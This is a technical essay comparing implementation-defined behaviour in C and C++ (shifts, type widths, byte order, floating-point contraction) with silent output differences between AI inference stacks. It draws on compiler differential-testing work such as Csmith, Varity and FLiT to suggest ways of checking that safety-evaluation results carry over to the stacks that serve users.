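# Implementation-defined behaviour in C and C++ and silent differences between AI inference stacks

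## Background on what C and C++ leave open and how a language model is run

In the C and C++ standards, implementation-defined behaviour is behaviour that the standard leaves to each compiler and platform, provided the compiler's makers document their choice. As a result, the same source file can compile without errors or warnings on two machines but compute different numbers on each.

Trained AI models can do something similar. A language model comes as a file of numbers, called weights, which a program combines with an input on some piece of hardware to produce an answer. Two combinations of software and hardware can produce different answers from the same weights and the same question, again with no error message. This matters for safety evaluations, which developers and outside bodies use to check, for example, whether a model refuses to help with a dangerous request. A team may run such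 a test on one combination while users get answers from another, and the result then applies to users only to the extent that the two combinations agree. C programmers have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, and their vocabulary for it is more exact than anything AI engineers yet have.

### Implementation-defined, unspecified and undefined behaviour

ISO/IEC's *Programming languages — C* (2022) is a working draft of C23, the edition of the C standard that ISO/IEC published in October 2024 as *Information technology — Programming languages — C* (2024). The draft has three main categories for what it leaves open.

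Behaviour is unspecified when the standard allows two or more results and sets no rule about which one occurs on a given occasion. The draft's example is the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Compiler makers don't have to document the order, and it may differ between two runs of the same line.

Implementation-defined behaviour is "unspecified behavior where each implementation documents how the choice is made". Every conforming compiler must therefore come with a document that lists its choices, such as the chapter *C Implementation-Defined Behavior* in the manual of GCC, the GNU compiler. Some of its entries defer to the platform's binary interface, the rules by which separately compiled programs on one system fit together, so the compiler's developers had no free choice on those points.

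Undefined behaviour is behaviour on which the standard places no requirements. Dereferencing a null pointer is the usual example. The program may crash, continue with a wrong value, or appear to work for years. Compilers use this freedom to optimise. Signed integer overflow is undefined, so a compiler may treat `x + 1 > x` as always true and delete a test that a programmer wrote to catch overflow.

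The C++ committee uses the same three terms with small differences. The C++20 draft's chapter *Terms and definitions* restricts implementation-defined behaviour to well-formed programs working on correct data, so a program can rely on it without containing a mistake. The C++23 draft's chapter *General principles* describes the language as "a parameterized nondeterministic abstract machine". The parameters are the implementation-defined points, which each platform sets once. The nondeterminism comes from the unspecified points, which can vary from one run to the next on a single platform. Anyone comparing two platforms has to distinguish the two kinds of point, because a difference between platforms means little until one knows how much results vary between runs on each one.

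The ISO/IEC draft defines an "implementation" as a particular set of software, running in a particular environment "under particular control options". Under this definition, the same compiler with a different optimisation flag is a different implementation.

### Why the standards leave room, and why nothing reports it

The oldest reason for leaving behaviour open is that hardware differs. Until C23, the C standard allowed three ways of representing negative integers because machines had once used all three. The standard still gives the ordinary integer type `int` the "natural size" of the machine rather than a fixed one.

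Speed is the other main reason, as shifts by too many places illustrate. Shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places or more is undefined. GNU's *Caveats for Shift Operations* says the logical answer would be 0, or −1 for a negative number shifted right, but the program gets whatever the machine's shift instruction produces. An x86 processor uses only the lowest five bits of the count, so a shift by 32 becomes a shift by 0 and leaves the number 5 as 5. A 32-bit ARM processor gives 0. If the committee had required 0 everywhere, compilers for x86 would have to add a comparison to every shift whose count they cannot predict, slowing even careful programs that never shift too far. The committee also has to consider existing software, because once platforms have made different choices and programs rely on them, any single rule breaks some of those programs.

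A C compiler may give no warning in such cases because the standard requires it to report only violations of a syntax rule or a "constraint". A constraint is a restriction that the standard marks as such, for example the ban on declaring one variable twice with different types. The draft states, "Diagnostic messages need not be produced in other circumstances." Shifting a negative number right violates neither a syntax rule nor a constraint. Often the compiler could not report it anyway, because the number's sign is known only when the program runs. The processor then executes the instruction and returns an ordinary-looking integer. Optional warnings and analysis tools catch some of these cases.

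### The signed right shift

A right shift, written `>>`, moves the bits of a number to the right and drops those that fall off the end. Shifting a positive number by one place halves it and discards the remainder, so `5 >> 1` is 2. For a negative number, the result depends on what fills the vacant place on the left.

Practically all machines today store signed integers in two's complement. In a 32-bit integer the leftmost bit counts for −2³¹ and every other bit for a positive power of two. An arithmetic shift copies the leftmost bit into the vacant place, while a logical shift puts a 0 there:

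```
-5                11111111 11111111 11111111 11111011
arithmetic >> 1   11111111 11111111 11111111 11111101  =          -3
logical >> 1      01111111 11111111 11111111 11111101  =  2147483645
```

The arithmetic shift halves −5 and rounds down, from −2.5 to −3. The logical shift has the same effect as halving 4,294,967,291, the unsigned number with the same bits. Ordinary division, `-5 / 2`, gives −2 because C rounds the quotient towards zero. Replacing a division by 2 with a shift, a common trick for speed, therefore changes the result for odd negative numbers even on a machine with arithmetic shifts. The first C standard also let each implementation choose which way to round a negative quotient, but the 1999 edition required rounding towards zero.

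C++ has settled the shift too. The chapter *Expressions* in the C++17 draft still made the result for negative numbers implementation-defined. The C++20 version defines `E1 >> E2` as E1 divided by 2 to the power E2, "rounded down", and a note adds that this is an arithmetic shift. But "down" could mean towards zero or towards negative infinity, and notes in an ISO standard aren't binding. Schultke (2023) pointed this out in *Clarify rounding for arithmetic right shift*, and the committee accepted the words "towards negative infinity" that June, so `-5 >> 1` is −3 in C++20.

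C23 requires two's complement, so the bits of −5 are now certain, but the result of shifting them right remains implementation-defined. The draft uses this case as its example of implementation-defined behaviour. *Bitwise operators on signed types* (Ghiron, 2026) points out that one paragraph of C23 on bitwise operators is left over from when C allowed several representations of signed integers, and proposes that the committee delete it. The proposed correction, filed in May 2026 and still open, would narrow the standard's list of implementation-defined points but keep right shifts of negative numbers on it. If a C23 program and a C++20 program include the same header file containing `-5 >> 1`, the expression has a guaranteed value only in the C++20 program.

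GCC's *Integers implementation* documents an arithmetic shift, and the GNU manual on shifts says that "only pedants" need worry. The Linux kernel depends on arithmetic shifts throughout, as a developer wrote in the mailing-list exchange that contains Gilbert's *drivers/iio*. The exchange was about drivers for sensors, which may deliver a 12-bit reading inside a 32-bit word. To restore the sign, the code shifts the reading 20 places left and then 20 places right. An arithmetic right shift preserves a reading of −5, whereas a logical one would turn it into 4091.

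MathWorks, by contrast, gives Polyspace, its tool for analysing C code, a setting that switches between the two shifts, because compilers differ. Both positions are reasonable, since someone who builds only with GCC can rely on its documented behaviour, while someone who takes over old code for a small embedded processor should check which shift the compiler uses. A standard allows more variation than engineers meet in practice, but they need to know both the permitted and the actual variation to anticipate problems on the next platform and understand those on the current one.

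### Sizes, byte order and some smaller cases

The draft requires an `int` to have at least 16 bits, a `long` at least 32 and a `long long` at least 64. A `long` has 64 bits on 64-bit Linux and 32 bits on 64-bit Windows. Suppose a program stores the length of a 3,000,000,000-byte file in a `long`. The number fits on Linux. On Windows the largest value a `long` can hold is 2,147,483,647, so the conversion is again implementation-defined. GCC documents that it reduces the value modulo 2³², which gives −1,294,967,296.

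The problem is worse if the program computes the number as a `long`. Multiplying 50,000 by 50,000 as `long` values gives 2,500,000,000 on Linux. On Windows the multiplication overflows, and signed overflow is undefined behaviour. So although the standard separates implementation-defined from undefined behaviour, the implementation-defined width of a type can determine whether another line of the program has defined behaviour.

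Byte order is the order in which a number's bytes are stored in memory. A little-endian machine, which stores the least significant byte first, reads the four bytes 01 00 00 00 as 1. A big-endian machine, which stores the most significant byte first, reads them as 1 × 256³, or 16,777,216. PCs and phones are little-endian, while IBM's mainframes and the number formats in many network protocols are big-endian. A program that copies bytes from a file straight into an integer works as long as the machines that write and read the file use the same byte order. If the byte orders differ, the program reads a record count of 1 as nearly 17 million, even though every instruction behaves as documented.

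The type `char`, which holds a single character, may be signed or unsigned. Compilers usually make it signed on x86 Linux and unsigned on ARM Linux. In an example from the ISO/IEC draft, a program stores a function's result in a `char` and then checks whether it equals −1, the usual signal for the end of a file. Where `char` is unsigned, −1 is stored as 255, so the comparison is never true and a loop that relies on this check to stop never ends.

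A bit-field is an integer stored in a stated number of bits. Similarly, C lets each compiler decide whether a bit-field declared as plain `int` is signed. A one-bit field can hold 0 and 1 if it is unsigned, but 0 and −1 if it is signed, so the test `flag == 1` can fail on a flag that the program has just set. Seacord (2026), in *Removing the Implementation-Defined Signedness of Bit-Fields, v3*, proposes that the next edition of C remove this choice. The change would continue a slow trend, also seen in the rules on division and negative numbers, of new editions leaving fewer points open as the machines that justified them go out of use.

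The order in which a function call's arguments are evaluated is unspecified, so compilers don't have to document it. If `next()` returns 1 the first time and 2 the second, a program that passes `next(), next()` as two arguments to one print call may print "1 2" or "2 1". Clang usually evaluates arguments from left to right, while GCC on x86 often evaluates them from right to left.

### Floating point

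Integer operations have exact answers, but computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and round after nearly every operation. C leaves much about floating-point arithmetic open, and of everything it leaves open, this is the closest to what happens inside a language model.

The draft permits a compiler to "contract" an expression by evaluating several operations as one, without rounding in between. The main use is the fused multiply-add, a single processor instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end, whereas separate instructions would round after both the multiplication and the addition. The fused version is faster and usually more accurate, but it can make `x*x - x*x` differ from zero.

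On a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits, x*x − x*x can give two different results when x is 1.23. The exact square is 1.5129, which rounds to 1.51. With separate instructions, both products round to 1.51 and the difference is 0. With a fused instruction, the program first computes one product and rounds it to 1.51. The fused instruction then computes the other product and the subtraction together, keeping the exact 1.5129 until the end, so the result is 1.5129 − 1.51 = 0.0029. In the 32-bit `float` format, setting x to 1 + 2⁻¹² has the same effect and leaves 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006.

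The sign of the remainder depends on which of the two products the compiler rounds first. A program that then takes the square root of the difference can get an invalid result on one platform and a harmless 0 on another. By default, GCC fuses the operations wherever the target processor has the instruction. A standard build for 64-bit ARM uses it, but one for 64-bit x86 does not, because the first processors of that family lacked it. The same source file compiled with the same compiler can therefore give different results on the two platforms.

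According to a footnote in the draft, contractions are permitted so that compilers can use fast instructions, but they "potentially undermine predictability". Programmers can forbid them with a line in the source code. Otherwise, whether and how a compiler contracts expressions is implementation-defined.

Excess precision can have the same effect. C allows a compiler to compute intermediate results in a wider format than the variables have, and older x86 processors did so by default, using 80-bit registers for 64-bit numbers. An assignment must round the value back to the narrower format. If a program stores `x*x` in a variable and then subtracts that variable from a newly computed `x*x`, only the stored product has been rounded. On the three-digit machine the difference is again 0.0029. The rules forbid a compiler from rounding a value just because it moves the value from a register to memory,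 but GCC was notorious for many years for doing so in 32-bit x86 programs.

The draft also makes the accuracy of the basic operations and of mathematical functions such as the exponential implementation-defined. Compiler makers must normally document implementation-defined behaviour, but the draft allows an exception here: "The implementation may state that the accuracy is unknown." The documentation can therefore be formally complete without giving users an accuracy figure they can use in calculations.

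### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically from several tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand. A program called a tokenizer cuts the input into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. In a chat, the chat template first adds markers for where the user's turn begins and where the model's reply should start. This template is the rule that turns a conversation into the exact token sequence the model reads.

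For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which every output number is a sum of products,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the w's are weights from the model's file, the x's are the incoming numbers, and n runs into the thousands. Between the multiplications come simpler operations, and a part called attention lets the numbers for each token draw on those for earlier tokens.

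After the last layer, one more multiplication produces the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token. A formula called softmax turns logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model chooses. With three candidate tokens and logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token rises to about 86%. The program then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or always takes the one with the highest score. Always taking the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding, or temperature 0, although the program skips the formula in that case because it would divide by zero. Random drawing makes answers vary even on a single machine, so greedy decoding is the natural starting point for testing what a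 change of machine does.

The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the whole procedure with the longer text until the model produces an end token or the program reaches a length limit. Each new token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so a 500-token answer from a model with 8 billion weights takes about 8 trillion operations, nearly all of them in floating point.

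Small differences matter because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 14.02 and 14.01, and a different way of rounding lowers the first by 0.02. Greedy decoding now picks the other token. If one token begins a refusal and the other begins a helpful answer, the rest of the two replies may have nothing in common. When the leading token is far ahead, the same rounding difference has no effect that a user could see.

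### The layers of an inference stack

Inference means running a trained model. The inference stack is everything between the model's weights and its output. Its central part is the inference engine, the program that loads the model and generates text. Widely used engines include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Hugging Face transformers. An engine leaves most of the arithmetic to libraries, which start kernels on an accelerator, a chip built to do many calculations at once, usually a graphics processor. Each kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.

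| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template and tokenizer | Turn a conversation into a sequence of token numbers, and the output back into text | Files that come with the model, or an engine's own version of them |
| Inference engine | Loads the weights, groups requests, runs the layers in order, picks tokens | vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Hugging Face transformers |
| Libraries and kernels | Carry out matrix multiplication, attention and the smaller operations | PyTorch, cuBLAS, FlashAttention |
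| Compilers and drivers | Translate kernels into machine instructions and start them on the chip | NVIDIA's CUDA, AMD's ROCm |
| Hardware | Executes the instructions, on one chip or on many | NVIDIA and AMD graphics processors, Google's TPUs, ordinary processors |
| Settings | Fix temperature, length limit, number format and the like | Command-line options, defaults in a configuration file |

A chatbot request passes down through all of these layers and back up for every token. Different organisations maintain different layers and update them on their own schedules, and an operator can replace one layer without changing the rest. An engine that serves many users also processes their requests in batches to keep the chip busy, so the calculation behind one person's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. Large models do not fit on one chip, so the engine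 must divide each multiplication among several chips and add up the partial results.

The comparison with C is partly literal, because inference stacks contain C and C++ code. llama.cpp is a C and C++ program, and many kernels for NVIDIA's chips are written in NVIDIA's dialect of C++. NVIDIA's compiler fuses multiplications and additions by default. The same latitude that can make `x*x - x*x` nonzero therefore applies to sums thousands of terms long inside the stack.

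## How portability engineers find and remove platform differences

Programmers who move C code between machines usually follow the same steps in order. They read each compiler's documentation of its implementation-defined behaviour, rewrite code that depends on it, and add checks for any dependence that has to stay, so that the build fails on platforms where the assumption is false. Then they test on as many platforms as they can. Each step misses some problems, and the later steps exist largely to catch what the earlier ones miss.

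### Reading the documented choices

The list of implementation-defined behaviours to look up is finite. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 114 kinds in C99, the 1999 edition of the C standard, along with 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 of unspecified behaviour.

Someone porting a program that shifts negative numbers needs one of the 114 entries from each compiler's manual. For the Sun Studio compiler, Oracle's *The result of a right shift of a negative-valued signed integral type* (2010) gives the result in one sentence as a "signed right shift", meaning an arithmetic shift. Microchip's *Integers*, from the manual of a compiler for small embedded processors, prints each clause of the standard with the compiler's choice beneath it. Microchip also has a common set of rules for all its compilers, under which *Right-Shifting Signed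 Values* gives −2 as the result of `-13 >> 3`.

A compiler's manual describes its implementation-defined behaviour but not where a particular program relies on it. To find those places, someone who knows what to look for has to search the source code.

### Removing the dependence

The best fix is to write code whose result doesn't depend on the compiler's choices. A program that stores file lengths in an `int64_t`, a type with exactly 64 bits, handles a 3,000,000,000-byte file correctly on both Linux and Windows. If a platform has no such type, the program doesn't compile, which is better than producing a wrong length.

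For byte order, the program reads a file one byte at a time and assembles the number itself. With the four bytes in an array `b` of type `unsigned char`, the code is:

```c
uint32_t n = (uint32_t)b[0]
           | (uint32_t)b[1] << 8
           | (uint32_t)b[2] << 16
           | (uint32_t)b[3] << 24;
```

The bytes 01 00 00 00 now give 1 on every machine, because shifts work on a number's value, not its layout in memory. The right shift of a negative number can be fixed in a similar way, with `x >= 0 ? x >> n : ~(~x >> n)`. The operator `~` inverts every bit, which turns −5 into 4. Shifting 4 right by one place gives 2, and inverting 2 gives −3, so the program gets the arithmetic result without shifting a negative number.

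Fixed-width types do not remove every platform difference, because C converts integer types narrower than `int` to `int` before doing arithmetic on them. On a machine with a 32-bit `int`, multiplying two `uint16_t` values of 65,535 therefore overflows a signed integer, which is undefined behaviour even though both variables are unsigned.

### Asserting what remains

Some dependences are too widespread or too useful to remove. The programmer can then state the assumption in the code, so that the compiler checks it on each new platform:

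```c
static_assert((-5 >> 1) == -3, "needs arithmetic right shift");
static_assert(sizeof(long) == 8, "needs a 64-bit long");
```

The compiler checks both conditions at compile time and, if either is false, stops and prints the message. On 64-bit Windows the second line stops the build, so engineers find the difference before it produces wrong numbers.

Configure-time checks cover facts that the language can't express, such as whether a library contains a particular function. Before the main build, a script compiles small test programs, runs some of them and records the results. The method works less well when engineers build on a PC for a different processor, because the script can compile test programs for that processor but usually can't run them.

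Assertions protect only against differences that someone anticipated, and they work better for integers than for floating-point numbers. A compiler may evaluate a constant expression such as `x*x - x*x` at compile time, rounding after each step, while the processor uses a fused instruction for the same expression at run time. A compile-time check can therefore pass on a platform where the running program gets a different result, so numerical programs need a self-test that runs on the actual machine.

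### Testing on several platforms, and what tools miss

The unexpected differences show up only when the program runs on another platform. A test that expects `-5 >> 1` to be −3 always passes with GCC, however much of the program depends on arithmetic shifts. Developers also often get a test's expected value by running the program once and recording its output, so that platform's behaviour becomes the expected result.

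Large projects therefore build and test on a matrix of compilers and machines. Variorum, a library for measuring and controlling computers' power use, is regularly tested on several generations of Intel processors, IBM's Power9, an ARM board, and graphics processors from NVIDIA and AMD. Few teams own that many machines, but an emulator can replace some of them. QEMU runs programs compiled for IBM's big-endian mainframes on an ordinary PC. A test that copies the bytes 01 00 00 00 straight into an integer fails there because it gives 16,777,216 instead of 1, while a version that assembles the number byte by byte passes. Three compilers, four optimisation levels and five machines already make 60 builds, so most teams test a selection.

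It would be easier if tools could find these problems on a single machine, as they often can for undefined behaviour. A sanitizer is a compiler option that adds checks to a program to report violations as it runs. GCC's shift sanitizer reports certain left shifts of signed numbers that C99 and C11 leave undefined, even though GCC gives them a definite result. It does not report `-5 >> 1`, because the standard permits the expression and GCC's manual documents its value.

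There are a few exceptions. Clang's sanitizers can report conversions that lose part of a number, and GCC can warn about many of them during compilation. But these options also flag a lot of harmless code, and many projects leave them off. Sanitizers also check only the lines that a test executes.

### Differential testing of compilers

Testing on more platforms is of little use if nobody knows what the right output is. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling whether a program behaves correctly for a given input, which testers call the test oracle problem. The problem is worst for automatically generated tests, because a person would have to work out each expected answer by hand.

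The standard way to find platform differences is differential testing, which McKeeman named in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). His group at Digital Equipment Corporation gave the same randomly generated program to several C compilers and examined the cases where the results differed. A machine can run millions of these tests, and people need to look only at the disagreements.

The group generated tests at seven levels of quality. The lowest level was random characters, which rarely got past the part of the compiler that splits text into words. Higher levels added correct syntax and then correct types, and from the fifth level up, most programs compiled and ran. Many of those stopped at a division by zero, because C comparisons produce 0 or 1 and so zeros were common. Programs at the top level followed a template that printed the variables at the end to make differences visible.

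Two compilers can disagree without either being wrong, for example because they evaluate a function's arguments in different orders. McKeeman's system filtered out some of these disagreements. When two compilers disagreed, it generated the same program again with every arithmetic operator replaced by a function that checked for violations of the standard, such as a shift by too many places. If a check failed, the system discarded the test. McKeeman also printed only a few digits of each floating-point number to keep rounding differences out of the results.

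A random program of 500 or 600 lines is useless as a bug report. The system therefore tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement, and kept each change that preserved the failure. This often took more than 10,000 compilations and left only a few lines.

McKeeman also suggested using differential testing when a company replaces an old compiler with a new one. The old compiler's output is the reference, and the test flags every disagreement with it, "correct or not", because customers depend on the old behaviour. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes engineers at Google running two versions of a program on the same input in this way.

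### Csmith

The best-known successor to McKeeman's system is Csmith, which Yang and colleagues built at the University of Utah. It generates programs that have exactly one permitted meaning once the implementation-defined choices are fixed. If two compilers make the same choices but the compiled programs behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong.

Csmith first generates some data types and then writes a program. At each step it picks a kind of statement or expression at random, using a table of probabilities, and fills in variables and functions. It then checks the new fragment and discards it if it could be unsafe. To do this, Csmith tracks which variables each expression may read or change. If it has written `p + func()` and `func` might change `p`, the result could depend on which operand the compiler evaluates first, so Csmith discards the call. For arithmetic that might overflow,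 it inserts small wrapper functions that test the operands when the program runs. The finished program prints a checksum of its global variables, and the tester compares the checksums.

Even with these precautions, keeping undefined behaviour out was hard. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) reports that development versions of Csmith sometimes generated programs with undefined behaviour, which compiled and ran without visible problems until a separate analysis tool caught them. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* that shortening a test can also introduce undefined behaviour. For instance, deleting the line that gives a variable its first value can leave a short program that still produces different results under two compilers, but the difference is no longer evidence of a compiler bug.

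In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the project that includes Clang. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler the group tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that compares 1 with 255, so the function treated 1 as larger. CompCert, a compiler whose optimisations have a machine-checked proof of correctness, did best. Bugs in its unproved parts caused wrong code at first, but after about six processor-years of testing the group could find no wrong-code bugs in the latest development version.

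The compilers' test suites had missed these bugs. Adding 10,000 random programs to the suites raised the share of source lines they exercised by less than half a percentage point. The earlier tests had therefore already run nearly all the code that Csmith reached, but not in the combinations that failed.

With three or more compilers, a tester can run the same program through each and suspect any compiler whose output disagrees with the majority. This works only if the compilers don't share mistakes. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because different compilers represent programs very differently internally, so their bugs differ too.

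Csmith's developers didn't try to avoid implementation-defined behaviour, because they believed that realistic C programs can't do without it. They sorted platforms into three groups by the widths of `int` and `long`, and compared compilers only within a group. On x86-64 Linux, `int` has 32 bits and `long` has 64, while on a 32-bit ARM processor both have 32. A difference in output between those two groups isn't evidence of a compiler bug, but someone porting a program from one to the other needs to know about it. Csmith's success at finding compiler bugs therefore depends on excluding most portability problems.

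### Numerical results that may legitimately differ

Csmith also left out floating-point numbers, for which tests should not require exact agreement. NVIDIA notes in a white paper that virtually all mainstream systems follow IEEE 754, the standard for how floating-point operations round. Two programs can still produce different results while following the standard at every step, because their compilers arranged the steps differently.

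The usual remedy is a tolerance. A test accepts a result a in place of an expected result b if

|a − b| ≤ t₁ + t₂ × |b|,

where t₁ is an absolute allowance, needed when b is near zero, and t₂ a relative one. With t₁ at 0 and t₂ at 0.001, a program may return anything from 999 to 1,001 where the test expects 1,000. The difficulty lies in choosing the numbers. A tight tolerance raises alarms about harmless rounding, and a loose one lets real errors through.

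A higher-precision reference shows which of two results is closer to the exact value. If `x*x - x*x` in the 32-bit format gives 0 on one platform and 2⁻²⁴ on another, an engineer can repeat the calculation in the 64-bit format. The square of any ordinary 32-bit number fits there without rounding, so the difference is 0 with or without fusing, and the engineer knows which platform is off and by how much. Berkeley TestFloat similarly checks single operations on floating-point hardware against a software implementation.

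### Varity and the frequency of disagreement

*Varity*, a tool from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, applies random differential testing to numerical code. It generates short floating-point programs and inputs, compiles the programs with different compilers and optimisation levels, and compares the printed results.

Laguna (2019), in *Tools and Techniques for Floating-Point Analysis*, shows a program that printed 1.3438 × 10³⁰⁶ with GCC and Clang but −0 with IBM's compiler, with optimisation turned off in all three. IBM's compiler uses fused instructions by default. Without them, two products in the program are too large for the format and become infinite, and subtracting one infinity from the other gives NaN, the marker for an invalid result. Any "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so the program skips the instruction that sets the result to zero. A fused instruction doesn't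 round the first product to infinity before the subtraction, so no NaN arises, the comparison is true and the program sets the result to zero.

Wang and Rubio-González (2025), in *LLM-Based Program Generation for Triggering Numerical Inconsistencies Across Compilers*, measured how often the results of such programs differ between compilers. They compiled 1,000 programs with GCC, Clang and nvcc (NVIDIA's compiler for graphics processors) at six optimisation levels. They compared each pair of compilers at each level, making 18,000 comparisons, and counted any difference in the bits as a disagreement. For Varity's programs, the results differed in 11.93% of comparisons. GCC and Clang, which both compiled for the CPU, differed from each other in about 3.5% of comparisons, while each differed from nvcc in about 16%.

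The researchers then had a language model write the test programs, partly by varying earlier ones that had caused disagreements, and the rate rose to 26.56%. Over 92% of these disagreements were between two ordinary numbers, which are harder to notice than the infinities and NaNs that dominated Varity's results. Even under strict settings, with optimisation and fused instructions both off, 657 of 3,000 comparisons (22%) disagreed. One likely reason is that nvcc uses NVIDIA's library for functions such as sines and exponentials, while the other two compilers used GNU's.

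These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary software gives different results, because the tools generate programs to provoke differences. Wang and Rubio-González note that some differences may reflect permitted choices and that they can't rule out undefined behaviour in the generated programs.

### FLiT and the search for the responsible function

Varity's random programs can show that compilers differ, but a scientist with a 100,000-line simulation needs to know whether her own program is affected and where. FLiT, a testing tool from the University of Utah and Livermore, is designed to answer both questions. Bentley, Briggs and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Compiler-Induced Variability and Performance Tradeoffs*, treat a result as reproducible if it lies within an acceptable range of a trusted baseline, usually a compilation that has worked well for years. The program's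 developers must define what is acceptable by supplying a function that takes two results and returns 0 if they count as equal and a positive number otherwise.

Bentley and colleagues applied FLiT to MFEM, a library for simulations in physics and engineering, using 244 combinations of compiler and options on 19 example programs. Of the 4,636 results, 1,086 differed from the baseline. About half of the results from Intel's compiler differed, compared with 6.0% for GCC and 1.8% for Clang. Requiring exact agreement often did not make the program slower, since in 14 of the 19 examples the fastest version matched the baseline bit for bit.

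To find the cause of a difference, FLiT compiles every source file twice, once with the trusted settings and once with the suspect ones, and links mixtures of the two. Suppose there are eight files and only file 6 causes the difference. FLiT first links the suspect versions of files 1 to 4 with the trusted versions of the rest. This program gives the same result as the fully trusted one, so the search moves to files 5 to 8. Using the suspect versions of 5 and 6 reproduces the difference, but using only that of 5 does not, which leaves 6. FLiT then repeats the search among the functions in that file. In MFEM, which has almost 3,000 functions, a search took 30 runs on average.

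The shortcut relies on each responsible function causing a measurable difference by itself, and on different sets of responsible functions never producing exactly the same difference. Without these conditions, FLiT might have to try every combination of functions. At the end, it checks that the functions it found reproduce the whole difference together, and warns the user if they don't.

In one MFEM example, the relative error reached 197%, and the search traced it to a single function that multiplies a matrix by its transpose and adds the result to another matrix. The search identified the responsible files in 880 of the 1,086 cases, and the responsible functions in 660 of those 880. Many of the failures occurred because mixing files compiled by Intel's and GNU's compilers sometimes produced programs that crashed.

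The most striking case was Laghos, a simulation of compressible gases. With IBM's compiler, raising the optimisation level from 2 to 3 changed the computed energy by about 11% and gave the gas a physically impossible negative density. It also made the program more than twice as fast, which gave the developers a reason to want the higher level. They had needed weeks to find the cause by hand, and FLiT found it again in 14 runs and 40 minutes. Laguna reports that compiling one function at level 2 and everything else at level 3 lowered the energy from 144,174.9 to 129,664.9. He gives 129,941.1 for the whole program at level 2, which would leave a gap of 0.2%, but Bentley and colleagues give 129,664.9, which would exactly match. The developers' comparison function determines whether a 0.2% gap counts as agreement.

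FLiT needs a program that gives the same result every time it runs on one platform. Otherwise, a difference between two runs could come from chance rather than from the swapped file. The version that Bentley and colleagues describe doesn't support GPUs, because how GPUs schedule work can change the order of additions.

### What could carry over to AI models

Engineers who run language models can borrow all of these moves, but each has a condition that C programmers often take for granted.

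| Move | Example from C | Condition for an inference stack |
|---|---|---|
| List | Look up the right shift in each compiler's manual | Someone who can see every layer writes its choices down, since no standard obliges the makers to |
| Remove | Assemble numbers byte by byte | The operator controls the layer and accepts any loss of speed |
| Assert | Stop the build unless `long` has 64 bits | A program can read the property before the model starts serving, and its right value is known |
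| Vary | Run the tests on an emulated mainframe | The tester has a second stack that differs in the layer under suspicion |
| Compare | Give one program to several compilers | Both stacks receive the same input, and the tester knows how much each varies from run to run |
| Locate | Link half the files from each compilation | Results repeat, and the parts are separate enough to swap one at a time |

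Of these techniques, comparing implementations changes most when applied to inference stacks. When compilers disagree on a Csmith program, the disagreement proves a bug because the C standard allows only one answer. No standard defines the right next token for a language model, so a disagreement between two stacks proves only that they differ. Someone has to define which differences matter, as FLiT's users do. A safety evaluation would probably compare whether the model refused rather than whether two logits agree to the sixth digit. A majority vote is also weaker evidence for inference engines than for compilers, because the engines often call the same libraries, and three of them may agree only because they run the same kernel.

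## Listing the choices a trained model leaves to the software that runs it

No standards body keeps a list of implementation-defined points for language models, so anyone who moves a model from one inference stack to another has to write one. For each layer, the list should state who made the choice, where they documented it, and what a tester would notice if another stack chose differently.

| Layer | Who makes the choice | Where to look it up | How a difference would show |
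|---|---|---|---|
| File format and byte order | Whoever converts the model | Format specification, file header | An error message or nonsense text |
| Number format | The converter for storage, the engine or its operator for calculation | File header, engine settings | Slightly different logits, now and then a different answer |
| Tokenizer | The model's developer, or the engine's developers if they wrote their own version | Files that come with the model, engine source code | Different token numbers for the same text |
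| Chat template and special tokens | The model's developer, the converter or the engine's developers | Template file; for additions by the engine, often only its source code | Fluent replies with lower scores |
| Sampling defaults | The engine's developers, unless the operator overrides them | Usually the manual or a configuration file | Different wording, sometimes even at temperature 0 |
| Length limits | The evaluator, the operator or the engine's developers | Settings and manual | Replies that stop midway, or that ignore part of a long prompt |
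| Kernels | Library developers; the engine may pick among several while running | Release notes, logs, source code | Slightly different logits |
| Parallelism | The operator | The command that starts the engine | Slightly different logits |
| Caching and batching | The engine's developers and the traffic at that moment | Manual for the default, nowhere for the state during a request | Different answers to one prompt at different times |
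| Hardware | The operator or cloud provider | Known on one's own machines, seldom for a hosted service | Slightly different logits |
| Routing | The service that passes requests on | Sometimes the data returned with a reply | Answers that change in quality between requests |
| Product settings | The company that runs the application | Release notes, if anywhere | User complaints while tests of the model look normal |

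Some of these rows matter much more than others. The largest score changes that researchers have traced to a cause come from special tokens, sampling defaults and length limits, none of which involve rounding.

### What a model file specifies

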